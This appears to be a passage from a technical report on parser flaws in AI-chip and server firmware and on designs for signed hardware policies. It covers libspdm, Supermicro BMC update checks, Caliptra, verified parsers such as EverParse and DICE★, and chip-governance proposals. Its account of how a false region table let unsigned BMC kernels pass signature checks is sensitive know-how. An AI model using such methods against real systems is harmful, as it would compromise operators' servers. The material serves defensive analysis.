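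## The parsers AI accelerators and their servers already contain

AI accelerators depend on parsers even without signed policies. Small processors on the accelerator and on the server's mainboard already read firmware images, configuration tables, certificates and update files, either before the server's operating system starts or beneath it while it runs. Companies have published few flaws in this code, and they often don't say what the code was reading. The best-documented case is Supermicro's server-management firmware, where data in an update file could determine which parts of the file the signature covered.

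### What an accelerator reads

Several components of an accelerator have their own firmware and may come from different companies. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes chips that enforce rules on AI development. It explains that secure boot and, on some devices, rollback protection limit which firmware a component will run. To apply these checks, the chip has to parse part of the firmware image before it can trust any of it.

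| Input | Who can supply it | Does a signature protect the parser? |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware header and signature | Anyone who can write to the board's flash memory or send an update | No, because the chip must read them to check the signature |
| Tables that describe the board, such as its memory and power settings | The same people | Only if the signature covers the tables and the chip checks it first |
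| Commands from the driver | Whoever controls the server's operating system | No |
| Attestation messages and certificates | The other party to the exchange | Not for the opening messages |
| Updates passed on by a management controller | Whoever controls that controller | Not for the container |

NVIDIA still calls the main firmware package on a GPU board the VBIOS, short for video BIOS, although its data-centre GPUs don't drive a screen. Many of the small processors inside NVIDIA's GPUs use RISC-V, an open design for processor instructions. AMD's accelerators also have a secure processor, which checks firmware before other parts of the chip run it.

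Petrie and Aarne repeat the usual figure of 10 to 40 RISC-V cores per NVIDIA GPU, which comes from a talk by NVIDIA's Frans Sijstermans at an industry summit in October 2024. TechSpot quotes a post by Nick Brown, who was there and gave the range for "every Nvidia chip". Larabel (2024), in *NVIDIA Shipping Around One Billion RISC-V Cores In Their 2024 Products*, called the total of around one billion an unofficial estimate. RISC-V International's fuller account of the talk, *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025), gives the same range for a typical "chipset", depending on its configuration. The range therefore describes NVIDIA's chips in general, and a particular data-centre GPU could be anywhere within it.

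The number of cores is also a poor guide to the number of parsers. The cores serve more than 30 purposes, such as controlling memory or video and managing power or security, but they share one set of software, including the boot code and common libraries. A flaw in a shared parser could therefore affect many cores, although NVIDIA would have to repair it only once.

The most important of these processors for an attacker is probably the GPU system processor (GSP). On older GPUs, the driver set the chip's control registers directly. Now it sends higher-level commands to the GSP, which translates them into register settings. Because these commands come from the server's operating system, an operator with administrator rights can send malformed ones without having to bypass a signature check. The GSP has full access to the GPU, including its memory. NVIDIA limits the damage with a *separation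 kernel*, a small program that keeps software on the same processor in isolated partitions.

### Reading an attestation report

An accelerator can also prove what it is running through *attestation*, in which it sends a signed report containing *measurements*, mostly hashes of its firmware and configuration. A verifier program checks the signature and the device's certificates, then compares the measurements with known-good values. The device and the verifier must parse each other's messages, and the verifier also needs an X.509 parser, with the problems described earlier.

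A verifier can misjudge a genuine report without a memory-safety error. NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and keep working. This changes the measurements, and drivers older than version r550.127.05 did not recognise the new values, so attestation failed. NVIDIA said correctly that this was not a security vulnerability. Rejecting the unfamiliar values was safer than what the Windows boot managers did in 2016, but it could still put a working GPU out of use.

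To avoid such mismatches, an operator has to update the device and the verifier together. For one confidential-computing mode on Hopper, NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* lists minimum versions of the VBIOS, the host's kernel and the verifier. An AI chip that accepts updated policies would need similar coordination between the policy format and the firmware that reads it.

The messages usually follow SPDM, a standard from the industry body DMTF. DMTF's sample implementation is libspdm, and NVIDIA's open-source Linux driver includes parts of it. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-32690* (2023) describes a flaw in how libspdm read one number from a device. Early in the exchange, the device describes its capabilities, including how long it may need for cryptographic work. It gives this time as an exponent, CTExponent, and the waiting time in microseconds is

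2^CTExponent

An exponent of 20 allows about one second, and 40 allows almost 13 days. The field is one byte long, so a device can send any exponent up to 255. If the exponent is 64 or more, the result doesn't fit in a 64-bit number. Before version 2.3.3, libspdm stored the exponent without checking it and later used it to calculate the timeout.

An attacker would need to control the device or its connection to the server, and could probably make the verifier wait far too long or calculate a meaningless timeout. A signature could not prevent this, because libspdm has to set the timeout before it receives the device's signed answer to the verifier's challenge, even though that answer can also cover the earlier messages. The fix is to check the exponent's range as soon as the message arrives. The other libspdm flaw from that year, listed in NVD's *CVE-2023-31127* (2023), is an authentication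 error, not a parsing error.

### Advisories that do not name the input

The clearest public records of input-handling flaws in NVIDIA's own firmware are for DGX Spark, a desktop machine for AI developers. They show that NVIDIA's firmware can have such flaws, but not that the firmware in its data-centre accelerators does.

One of these flaws, CVE-2025-33194, is in a component called SROOT. GCVE (2025) classifies it as "Validate Before Canonicalize", meaning the firmware checked data before converting it to a standard form. Suppose a program rejects "debug" and only then converts its input to lowercase. It would let "DEBUG" through and then treat it as "debug". In SROOT, the error could leak information or stop the machine. The fix for this type of flaw is to convert the data first and then check exactly what the program will use.

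Another component, OSROOT, could read from an invalid memory address and stop the machine. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33191* (2025) classifies this as an input-validation flaw of medium severity. Neither record identifies the data that triggers the flaw, so readers cannot tell whether the firmware read it before or after checking a signature, or whether a signature covered it.

A third DGX Spark record, from August, gives even less detail. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) describes a high-severity out-of-bounds write (8.2 out of 10) in the system firmware that could let a privileged attacker run code. The flaw could be a parser flaw much like BootHole, or it could have nothing to do with parsing.

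Three published flaws in NVIDIA's data-centre systems have causes unrelated to parsing. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Hopper HGX 8-GPU* (2025) includes weak access control in the GPU's VBIOS. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) covers an unsafe debug setting. The third flaw lets an administrator of one management controller take over another.

The scarcity of public reports of parser flaws in data-centre GPUs doesn't show that few exist, because outsiders can't examine these chips as easily as they can GRUB2. GRUB2's source code is public, while NVIDIA's boot firmware is mostly closed and data-centre GPUs are expensive to experiment on. Companies also have little reason to announce flaws that they find and fix before a product goes on sale. NVIDIA has an internal team that attacks its own designs, and it writes some of its firmware in SPARK, a language suited to mathematical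 proof. Good security work may therefore explain some of the scarcity, though outsiders can't tell how much.

Any count of these flaws is therefore a minimum, and probably a low one. NVIDIA could make its records much more useful by including in each one what the firmware was reading and whether it had already verified a signature.

### An update file that chose what was signed

Far more is known about Supermicro's firmware, because outside researchers took apart its update files and published what they found. The firmware runs on the *baseboard management controller* (BMC), a small, separate computer on a server's mainboard. Administrators use the BMC to monitor, update and restart the server remotely, even when the server is off.

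In January 2025 Supermicro disclosed three flaws in the code that checks BMC updates. It credited Alexander Tereshkin of NVIDIA's offensive security team, who had also worked on the 2009 attack on Intel's boot logo. Two of the flaws were ordinary buffer overflows. Binarly's *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025) explains that the BMC copied a field from the update into a 1,024-byte buffer without checking that it fit (CVE-2024-10238). The BMC also used the file's count of entries to read without checking it (CVE-2024-10239). The BMC has to read the image's description before it can check the signature, and both errors were in the code that reads it, so an attacker did not need a signing key. Supermicro fixed both by adding size checks.

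The third flaw, CVE-2024-10237, was a design mistake. According to Ivanov's September 2025 post for Binarly, the BMC checks an update by first taking Supermicro's public key from the firmware it is already running and the signature from the new image. It then reads a table in the image that lists the position and size of *regions* such as the bootloader and the kernel. Finally, it joins the signed regions, hashes the result and checks the signature against that hash.

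The hash covered the contents of the regions but not their positions. Suppose an image has its kernel at position 100 and empty space at position 300. An attacker could copy the genuine kernel to 300, change the table to match and put a different kernel at 100. The BMC would hash the genuine kernel and accept the signature, but when it restarted, it would run the attacker's kernel at 100.

The table was itself in a signed region, which should have prevented this. But the BMC found the table by searching the image for a marker and used the first match. An attacker could therefore put a false table in front of the genuine one, and the BMC would use the false table while the genuine one still contributed to the hash.

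### Three rounds of repairs

Supermicro needed three attempts to fix this because Binarly's researchers got around the first two (Ivanov, 2026, *Have you patched?*). The table includes a second group of Supermicro boards, which use a different kind of table at a fixed position.

| Flaw | What the BMC required | What it overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10237 (January 2025) | A valid signature over the regions in the first table it found | A false table could come first |
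| CVE-2025-7937 (September 2025) | Also, regions only in approved positions | A false table could still come first and describe all the signed content as one region |
| CVE-2025-6198 (September 2025, second group) | A valid signature over the regions in a table at a fixed position | The table could point to signed content that had moved |
| CVE-2025-12006 (January 2026) | The table at a fixed position, inside one of the listed regions | That region did not have to be signed |
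| CVE-2025-12007 (January 2026, second group) | The same | That region could be a single byte long |

Each repair blocked the researchers' example but left it possible for the BMC to use a table that the signature did not cover. The second repair also removed the checks that the first had added. Supermicro's programmers treated each report as a list of layouts to forbid, much as node-forge's developers added one ASN.1 check at a time.

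With the third repair, the BMC on the first group of boards requires the table it reads to be the signed one, with the right position and size. If an attacker changes the table, the hash changes too and the signature check fails. On the second group, the BMC allows signed regions to start at only two positions in the image, so an attacker can't move anything important. Ivanov reviewed the new code and concluded that it fixes the flaws.

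Supermicro still signs with the same key, so old, vulnerable images still have valid signatures. The BMC rejects them only because their kernels are in locations the new check does not allow. If a future release fixes another flaw but keeps the same layout, this check will not prevent rollback to the flawed version, and Supermicro will need another protection.

The other weakness affects the second group of boards. Their original check ran in a protected environment, separate from the BMC's main operating system, but Supermicro put the new checks in the main system. According to Ivanov, an attacker who already has full control of that system could bypass them.

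One Supermicro board, the X12STL-F, has a simpler design. Binarly found that it calculates the hash over regions fixed in its code, so an update cannot change which regions the signature covers. Supermicro must change the checking code before it can change the layout, but that seems a minor drawback for firmware from a single manufacturer. However, Supermicro had not switched on the board's hardware root of trust, so someone with physical access could write any firmware directly to the flash chip.

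The same mistake could occur in a signed policy for AI chips if the file listed which of its own sections are signed. The signature should cover the whole file except the signature itself, and the chip should hash exactly the bytes it will later use.

### From the management controller to the accelerator

An attacker needed administrator rights on the server or on the BMC's web page to send a false update. Supermicro rated the January 2026 flaws 7.2 out of 10 and knew of no malicious use. The company is a major supplier of AI servers, but its list of affected boards, which has more than 100 entries, does not show which ones hold accelerators.

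As with BootHole, needing administrator rights would not stop an operator from attacking his own machines. The BMC also keeps the new firmware after a restart. Ivanov warns that an attacker could go on to control the server's main operating system.

The hardware root of trust did not stop the attack on the second group of boards because at start-up it checked only the BMC's bootloader, which then started the altered kernel without checking it. The kernel's only protection on these boards was the check at update time.

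A compromised BMC does not automatically give an attacker control of the GPUs. In NVIDIA's HGX systems, the GPU board has its own controller, and each GPU checks its own firmware. But the separation between the two controllers has failed before. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-23337* describes a flaw that let a BMC administrator become an administrator of the GPU board's controller in systems with GB200, GB300 and B300 chips. An attacker with that access still could not sign GPU firmware, but could probably send malformed updates to the GPU's parser as often as they liked.

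### Caliptra's image format

Caliptra, the CHIPS Alliance's open root of trust, shows how a data-centre chip can check an image that contains a table. Much of its code is in Rust, which prevents most memory errors. Its ROM has to read one main file, which contains a small first-stage program and the runtime firmware.

The file begins with a *manifest* that has three parts. The first contains separate public keys and signatures from the chip's vendor and its owner. The second is a short header. The third is a table of contents that lists each program's size, hash, version, position in the file and load address in memory.

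The ROM checks these parts in order. It compares a hash of the vendor's keys with a value in the chip's fuses, then uses the keys to verify the signatures on the header. The header contains a hash of the table, and the table contains a hash of each program. The ROM therefore verifies the table before acting on any position or size in it. The table cannot change what the signatures cover, because they always cover the header.

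This is close to the Nintendo 3DS's scheme, in which a signed header contained a hash of each section, but Caliptra's ROM has less to interpret. Its manifest mostly has fields with fixed sizes and positions, so the ROM can find a key or signature without following a chain of lengths. After verifying the signature, the ROM still checks that the memory addresses are within the allowed range and that the two programs do not overlap. The equivalent check in the 3DS's Boot9 missed some overlaps.

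Caliptra also produces certificates for attestation. Its ROM fills in fields in fixed templates, so it can write X.509 certificates without containing a general X.509 parser.

Newer versions of Caliptra can also read a second signed manifest, which contains hashes of other firmware on the same chip. Before a program loads one of those images, it has Caliptra check whether the image's hash is in the manifest. The manifest is already a simple signed policy, because it lists what the chip may run.

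A small format does not make the whole design safe. The timing flaw in ROM versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 did not depend on a manifest parsing error.

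## Designs that remove parser flaws, and what they leave

A device's maker can avoid parser flaws by leaving the parser out. If the device has to read a file, it can check the signature before it reads the contents. The maker can also write the parser in a safer language, prove it correct or isolate it from keys. Each of these defences would have stopped some of the earlier attacks, but none alone would reliably have stopped the Windows boot managers of 2016 from misreading valid policies, because that failure involved versions and missing fields.

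### Files with a fixed layout

Suppose every policy for a device is exactly 128 bytes long and consists of sixteen four-byte numbers and a 64-byte signature. The device always finds the third number at bytes 8 to 11. An attacker can't supply a false length because the file contains no lengths, and the program does no arithmetic on untrusted numbers to find a field. Most of the overflows in GRUB2, the logo parsers and Supermicro's update code began with a size or count that the program took from the file.

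The program still has to check the values. The timeout exponent in libspdm was a single byte in a known place, yet it caused a fault.

Fixed-size formats handle lists poorly. If a policy can name up to eight approved programs, every policy needs eight slots, even if most are empty, and adding a ninth program requires a new format. Such limits are usually acceptable for a settings file, but not for a picture or a file system.

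A designer can restrict the cryptography in the same way. *DICE*, by Tao, Rastogi and colleagues, describes boot code that issues X.509 certificates for only one signature algorithm, Ed25519. Every certificate names the same algorithm and has a public key of the same length, so the code has no alternatives to handle. This makes the algorithm harder to replace later, which matters now that vendors want quantum-resistant signatures. A format could reserve fixed places for one conventional and one quantum-resistant signature and require both, so the device would still not have to choose an algorithm.

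### Removing parsers from GRUB2

The maker of an existing bootloader can remove parsers from it. In March 2026, Julian Andres Klode of Canonical proposed this for the GRUB2 build that Ubuntu signs for Secure Boot, calling GRUB2's parsers "a constant source of security issues" in Ubuntu's *Streamlining secure boot for 26.10*. Canonical made the change in Ubuntu 26.10, which Ubuntu (2026) lists for release on October 15.

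| What signed GRUB2 reads to find the kernel | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| File systems | Btrfs, HFS+, XFS, ZFS | ext4, FAT, ISO 9660, SquashFS |
| Pictures | JPEG, PNG | None |
| Partition tables | Apple | GPT, MBR |
| Disk arrangements | LVM volumes, LUKS encryption, most software RAID | Plain partitions, RAID 1 |

Many users had objected to the proposal, but the list in *Ubuntu drops Btrfs, XFS & ZFS boot support with Secure Boot* (Sneddon, 2026) matches it. The change affects only the files that GRUB2 itself reads. Once running, the kernel can use all these file systems as before.

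When a developer asked which past flaws the change would have prevented, Tobias Heider listed 11 recent CVEs, all in code that he said Ubuntu doesn't use (Brockmeier, 2026, *Ubuntu's GRUBby plans*). One is an out-of-bounds write in the JPEG parser that might have let an attacker bypass Secure Boot.

The smaller GRUB2 would still have had the BootHole flaw, because it keeps the configuration language. It also keeps SquashFS support, which Ubuntu needs for its snap packages. Reviewers found flaws in that code in 2020 and again in 2025.

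People who keep their kernel on one of the removed file systems have to rearrange their disks, stay on version 26.04 or turn off Secure Boot. Turning off Secure Boot brings back all the parsers and also removes the signature check. Thomas Ward, a member of Ubuntu's Technical Board, warned that organisations with specific requirements would have to give up Secure Boot, and for them the change would make security worse. Canonical reduced this problem by making the change just after a long-term release, so the full signed GRUB2 keeps its support for ten years.

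As a compromise, a reader of Brockmeier's article suggested that the operating system convert pictures to a very simple format when it installs GRUB2, which would then need only a very simple parser. Signed policies could work the same way. The signer could write rules in any convenient language and convert them to a fixed layout before signing, so the complicated parser would run on the signer's computer instead of on every chip.

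### Checking the signature before reading the contents

If the contents vary in length, the device needs at least one length field, which can go in a short header. Suppose the header has a four-byte length and a 64-byte signature, and the device allows at most 4,096 bytes of contents. The device first rejects any file whose stated length is more than 4,096 or doesn't match the data it received. It then uses a key it already holds to check the signature over the length and the contents, treating the contents as plain bytes. It parses the contents only if the signature is valid.

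An attacker without the signing key can then reach only the signature check and the few lines of code that read the header. This order would have kept attackers from reaching both buffer overflows in Supermicro's update code. It would also have avoided OpenSSL's infinite loop, since a device that already holds the key doesn't need to read a certificate. It would have helped against BootHole and LogoFAIL only if someone had signed the configuration file and the logo. It would not have helped the Nintendo 3DS, whose flaw was in the signature check. Fixing that flaw required rebuilding the expected block and comparing it with the one recovered from the signature.

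The device also has to use the copy it checked. In Tao and colleagues' design, the first boot program loads the next one into memory, checks that copy and then starts it. If it checked the copy in memory but started the program from the flash chip, an attacker could replace the version on the flash chip between the check and the start.

Keeping the original bytes also removes the need to re-encode a certificate to check its signature. Some programs decode a certificate and then encode it again for this check, which works only if the new encoding is identical to the original. This is one reason for DER's strict rules. *OpenSSL needs an ASN.1 compiler*, a conference talk by Williams, describes a tool that stores the original bytes next to the decoded certificate. Williams argues that nobody would have needed DER if this had been common 40 years ago.

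The parser still has to handle the signer's own mistakes, such as CrowdStrike's faulty rules.

### Languages that prevent memory errors

Most firmware is written in C, which lets a program read or write past the end of an array. Rust normally checks each array index as the program runs and stops the program if the index is out of bounds. SPARK, a language NVIDIA uses for some of its firmware, has tools that try to prove before the program runs that no out-of-bounds access or arithmetic overflow can happen.

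The integer overflow in GRUB2's code for JFS symbolic links occurs when the code adds one to the path length. In Rust, with the usual release settings, the sum would still wrap around to zero, but the copy would fail because the destination was too short, and the machine would stop instead of running the attacker's code. In SPARK, the proof would fail at the addition, and the programmer would have to add the missing check.

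A memory-safe language would probably have protected the 3DS too. If Boot9 had been unable to read past the end of the signature block, an attacker would have needed a block that contained the correct 32-byte hash, and finding one by trying random signatures is not feasible.

Rust would not have prevented OpenSSL's endless loop. Firmware also needs some code that the compiler can't fully check, such as code that controls hardware. Rust programmers mark this code as "unsafe", so reviewers at least know where to look.

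### What researchers prove about parsers

Researchers can also prove mathematically that a parser does what its specification requires. Several projects use F★, a programming language in which the programmer states what a function must do and a tool checks that the code does it. Tao and colleagues give the example of a factorial function. Besides declaring that it takes an integer and returns another, as in an ordinary language, the programmer can require in F★ that the input is not negative and that the result is at least as large as the input.

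Programmers would rarely want to write such proofs by hand for every format. Ramananandro, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2019) present *EverParse*, a tool that generates a parser and its proof from a description of the format. The generated code has no memory errors, and a program that writes a message and reads it back gets the original values. The researchers also prove that every message has only one encoding, a property they call *non-malleability*. Microsoft has used verified parser generators in its operating system and cloud, mostly for network packets.

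Other researchers have applied these methods to certificates. *ASN1★* (Ni, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2022) formalised DER and proved that it is non-malleable. ARMOR (Debnath, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024) checks whole chains of X.509 certificates. However, the ASN1★ code is in OCaml and ARMOR's is in Haskell, and both languages normally need more supporting software than a boot program has. These tools may be more useful for testing, since a device maker could run its own parser and a verified one on the same certificates and investigate every disagreement.

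### DICE★: verified boot code

Tao and colleagues' program, DICE★, implements DICE, a standard that lets a device prove what firmware it is running. At power-on, a small program called the DICE engine combines a secret unique to the chip with a hash of the next program, L0. L0 uses the result to create keys and a certificate. If anyone changes L0, the keys change too.

The theorem about the engine is roughly that, if the engine finishes, it has calculated the correct value from the chip's secret and L0, shut off access to the secret and cleared its temporary memory. This kind of proof does not rule out an endless loop. The proof for L0 shows that its keys and certificates match the specification exactly. Both programs are also proved to be free of memory errors and not to reveal secrets through their timing.

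The researchers compared DICE★ with an ordinary handwritten version on a microcontroller.

| | DICE engine | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of F★, including proofs | 533 | 24,241 |
| Lines of C generated | 205 | 5,051 |
| Running time, DICE★ | 689 ms | 208 ms |
| Running time, handwritten version | 786 ms | 313 ms |
| Size, DICE★ | 68 kB | 92 kB |
| Size, handwritten version | 72 kB | 92 kB |

DICE★ was faster because the two engines used different signature algorithms and L0 used a small certificate library instead of a general one. The proofs did not make it faster, but the comparison shows that verified boot code need not be slower or larger than unverified code.

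Certificates took most of the effort. The ASN.1 and X.509 code makes up about two-thirds of L0's F★ lines, although DICE★ only writes certificates and doesn't read any that an attacker could supply. The researchers wanted a proof even for writing because, if two different descriptions of firmware could produce the same certificate, a device running malicious firmware might be able to pass for one running good firmware.

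The proof also depends on code it doesn't cover. The bootloader and the code specific to this microcontroller have 815 lines of C and 38 of assembly, about four times as much code as the verified engine. The function that should shut off access to the chip's secret is empty in this version because the microcontroller has no separate command for it, so the unverified bootloader has to do it instead. The proof relies on the F★ tools and the C compiler too, and it excludes attacks that disturb the hardware.

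### Verified parsers for signed messages

A later project covers data formats closer to what a signed policy would use. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) describes verified parsers for CBOR, a compact binary format similar to JSON, and for COSE, a standard for signing CBOR data. It also describes EverCDDL, a tool that generates a parser in C or Rust from a *schema*, a description of the fields a message may have.

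CBOR normally allows several encodings of the same value, so the number 5 can take one byte (05) or two (18 05). The verified parser accepts only the shortest form and requires the fields in a fixed order, so it rejects some COSE messages that the standard allows. This hardly matters if one company writes both the policies and the parser.

CBOR data can also contain lists nested to any depth. Many parsers use more memory for each level, so an attacker could exhaust a small chip's memory with a deeply nested file. The verified parser checks such a file with a fixed amount of working memory.

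The main theorem about EverCDDL is that, for any schema it accepts, its parser never reads two different messages as the same value, and any value a program can write reads back unchanged. The researchers also prove that if the signature-checking function returns any contents, those contents came from a well-formed message with a valid signature for the given public key.

The three parts of the project contain roughly 69,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs. The verified parser is fast enough for policies. It read a signed message in 2.4 microseconds, while checking the signature took 57 microseconds with a verified cryptographic library and 97 with OpenSSL. It was slower than two ordinary libraries on a 100 MB file of nested lists, taking 4.9 seconds when they took less than three, but a policy would be far smaller.

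These proofs can't show that the schema is right. The COSE standard gives its rules in prose and adds a schema as an aid, and the researchers found two places where the schema did not match the prose. In one, the prose forbids two particular header fields from appearing together, but the schema allowed it. The researchers corrected the schema by hand, because otherwise EverCDDL would have generated a proven parser for the wrong format.

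In a talk that also discussed DICE★, Mihalcea asked whether verified code can stay readable and maintainable with current tools. This is a fair concern about L0, which has almost five lines of F★ for every line of C. It is less of a problem with EverCDDL, because a programmer can add a field by changing the schema and rerunning the tool.

### Keeping a faulty parser away from keys

A device can also run its parser where a fault does less harm. Before it starts L0, the DICE engine blocks access to the chip's secret until the next restart. In the test microcontroller, the secret is in memory that returns only zeros once the chip has left its secure mode. An attacker who used a parser flaw to take over a later program could use that program's keys but could not read the chip's secret.

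Attestation might not reveal such an attack. DICE hashes each program before the program starts, so an attacker who takes over a running program leaves the hash and keys unchanged.

Isolation works better for boot logo parsers than for policy parsers. An attacker who controlled an isolated logo parser could do little more than show the wrong picture, but the rest of the chip gets its rules from the policy parser. An attacker who controlled that parser could not read the keys, but could make it output the most permissive rules the chip accepts. A designer can limit this by checking the signature outside the isolated part, so that only signed files reach the parser, and by giving the enforcing hardware limits that no policy can lift.

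### Rules for versions and unknown fields

In 2016, old Windows boot managers ignored the conditions in Microsoft's supplemental policies. The policies were validly signed and caused no memory error, so verifying first, using a safer language or isolating the parser would not have prevented the failure. A strictly fixed layout might have helped by accident if the new files had been a different size. But if Microsoft had put the new conditions in spare bytes, the old boot managers would still have ignored them.

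The usual kind of proof would not have helped either, because it compares one program with one specification, as the theorems about DICE★ and COSE do. An old boot manager could have matched its specification perfectly and still been vulnerable, because the specification predated supplemental policies. A useful theorem would have to cover two versions of the program and show that, for any signed file, the old version either refuses it or permits nothing that the new version forbids.

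Modern formats can have the same problem. One of Ramananandro and colleagues' examples, a schema for COSE keys, ends with a line that accepts any further fields. The generated parser puts these in a separate list, which the program using the parser can ignore. This makes it easy to add information later, but it is dangerous if a new field contains a restriction.

The choice of schema syntax can even make a parser miss a field that the schema defines. Suppose field 18 is an optional limit that must be a number, the schema also accepts unknown fields, and a file has text in field 18. If the schema joins the field and its type with an arrow (=>), the parser may treat field 18 as unknown, and the program then gets no limit. If the schema uses a colon instead, the parser rejects the whole file. Both schemas are valid and EverCDDL can generate a proven parser for either, so the schema's author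 has to know the difference.

Some simple rules would have prevented the 2016 failure if the old boot managers had already followed them.

| Rule for the program that reads the policy | What an old boot manager would have done with a supplemental policy |
|---|---|
| Refuse any format version it does not know | Refused it, if Microsoft had given the new format a new number |
| Refuse any field it does not know, unless the signer marked it as safe to ignore | Refused it because of the unknown conditions |
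| Require the signed content to state the type of file | Refused it because it was not a base policy |
| Require a device identifier or an explicit "all devices" | Refused it because it had neither |
| Forbid whatever the policy does not explicitly allow | Loaded it, but kept the ban on test-signing |

The second rule is stricter than the one for X.509 extensions. An X.509 issuer who forgets to mark a new restriction as critical creates a security hole. Under the stricter rule, a signer who forgets to mark a harmless field creates a policy that old devices refuse, which is inconvenient but will probably be noticed in testing.

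A designer can also include the type of file in the signature check. The signer adds a phrase such as "base policy" to the data before signing, and the device adds the phrase for the type it expects before checking. If someone installs a supplemental policy as a base policy, the phrases differ and the check fails, so the device never starts the parser. COSE has a place for such extra data, but Ramananandro and colleagues left it empty in their test program.

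These rules slow down changes. Before sending a policy with a new restriction, the signer has to update the firmware on every device or sign a separate policy in the old format. An old device that refuses the new policy also needs a safe rule for what to do next.

The rules have to be in the first firmware the manufacturer ships, or the device needs a hardware security counter to prevent rollback to firmware without them. DICE offers weaker protection. Under DICE, old firmware produces different keys, so an outside party can recognise it, but this helps only if the device needs something from that party.

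## Tracing a signed policy through an AI chip

Researchers have proposed AI chips that run only with a regulator's permission, or that enforce rules that can change after the chip is sold. Most of the designs have not been built. They range from a licence containing three numbers to a processor that could run almost any rule, so they differ greatly in how much the chip would have to parse.

### What each proposal makes the chip read

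The simplest proposal is *offline licensing*. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, even to chips already sold. A regulator would sign small licence files, each containing an allowance of clock cycles, the identifier of one chip and a licence number. The firmware would accept a licence if the identifier matched, the licence number was higher than any used before, the allowance was reasonable and the signature was valid. It would then count down the cycles and stop the chip at zero unless the owner had supplied another licence. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about six days at two billion cycles per second.

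Petrie gives a negative allowance as an example of an unreasonable one. Computers usually store −1 in 64 bits as the same pattern as the largest positive number that fits. If the regulator's software wrote −1 to mean "no allowance" and the chip read the field as a positive number, the chip could run for about 292 years. The signature would be valid, but firmware that enforced a maximum allowance would catch the mistake.

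The chip also has to record which licences it has used, in memory that the owner can't reset. Petrie suggests one-time fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used up one of 100 fuses, each would have to last about 18 days to cover five years, and the regulator could not stop the chip any faster than that. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number for each request and accept only a reply that the regulator had signed for that number.

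*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) uses this alternative and moves the check from firmware into thousands of small circuits spread across the chip. Each *security block* performs a simple but essential operation, such as routing data. It generates a 128-bit *nonce*, a random number used once, and works only if it has recently received a valid signature for that nonce. The public key is part of the circuit. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip like NVIDIA's H100. A block has almost nothing to parse, and the code that carries messages to and from it does not need to be trustworthy.

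The burden falls on the signer. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day. That is two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 per second, so the signing key would be in constant use and harder to protect than a key that signs a few firmware releases a year. The regulator could sign many nonces at once, but then each block would need a parser to find its own nonce in a list.

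*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much more ambitious design, FlexHEG, which puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the Guarantee Processor, between it and the outside world. The Guarantee Processor runs general-purpose code. Its rules could, for example, limit how much computation goes into training a model or require safety tests during training. The power to set these rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states.

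A Guarantee Processor would have to read much more than its rules. In Petrie and Aarne's design for linking chips securely, it parses a map of which chips may send data to which. In their scheme for counting the computation behind a model, each processor sends its log with its data, and the receiving processor merges that log into its own. For a million chips, the log would be about 30 MB. Encryption between the processors can show that a log came from another Guarantee Processor, but not whether someone has taken control of that processor.

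*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes firmware that disables a chip if someone moves it to an unauthorised place, tampers with it or lets its licence expire. It presents these features as a supplement to export controls and does not claim they would be perfectly secure.

### How flexHEG would accept new rules

Petrie and Aarne propose that the Guarantee Processor accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it, so that no single party could impose new restrictions. The number of signatures required could depend on the type of update. Replacing the whole system might need a large majority, while changing a setting within an agreed range might need a smaller one. An update could also change the update rules themselves, including who may sign and how many signatures the next update needs.

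The short published program for this check hashes the whole update, goes through the signatures, ignores unknown signers and repeated names, and accepts the update once it has counted *k* valid signatures. The logic is sound, but it relies on other code to parse the names and signatures and to supply *k*.

Suppose a new system needs four signatures and a new setting needs three. The number the chip requires then depends on the update's type. If the type were in an unsigned header, the owner could relabel a new system as a setting, and it would need only three signatures. The signatures should therefore cover the type as well as the contents. Each key should also appear under only one name in the list of authorised signers, because the program compares names and would count the holder of a key with two names as two signers.

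An update to the update rules can go wrong even when the chip reads it correctly. If a typo changed the required signatures from "three of five" to "six of five", the update could still be validly signed, but after installing it the chip could never accept another. The chip should refuse any rule that the listed signers could not satisfy.

Publishing an update does not make anyone install it. This matters little if the chip only reports which rules it is following, because the report shows the version. Petrie and Aarne suggest that enforcing new rules requires issuing chips regular licences that each specify a minimum version. Petrie and colleagues give the example of compulsory updates every three months.

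### US chip-security bills in late 2026

The main US chip bills do not appear to require a chip to read or obey a signed policy. The Chip Security Act, which aims to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China, comes closest. The text introduced in the Senate in May 2025, published by the U.S. Congress, defines a "chip security mechanism" as one that is physical or based on software, firmware or hardware. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

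The committee's version of the bill, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted an exported chip. Periodic audits at the customer's site would count, so chipmakers might not have to change their chips. Commerce could later require "enhanced" mechanisms, but it would have two years to assess them and up to two more to impose them. On-chip policies could be introduced at that stage, though the quoted text doesn't require them.

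Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips as options under the act. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it, but Nvidia has not confirmed this. A location signal would probably add a small parser, because the chip would have to read and answer a request, which could be a single fixed-length number.

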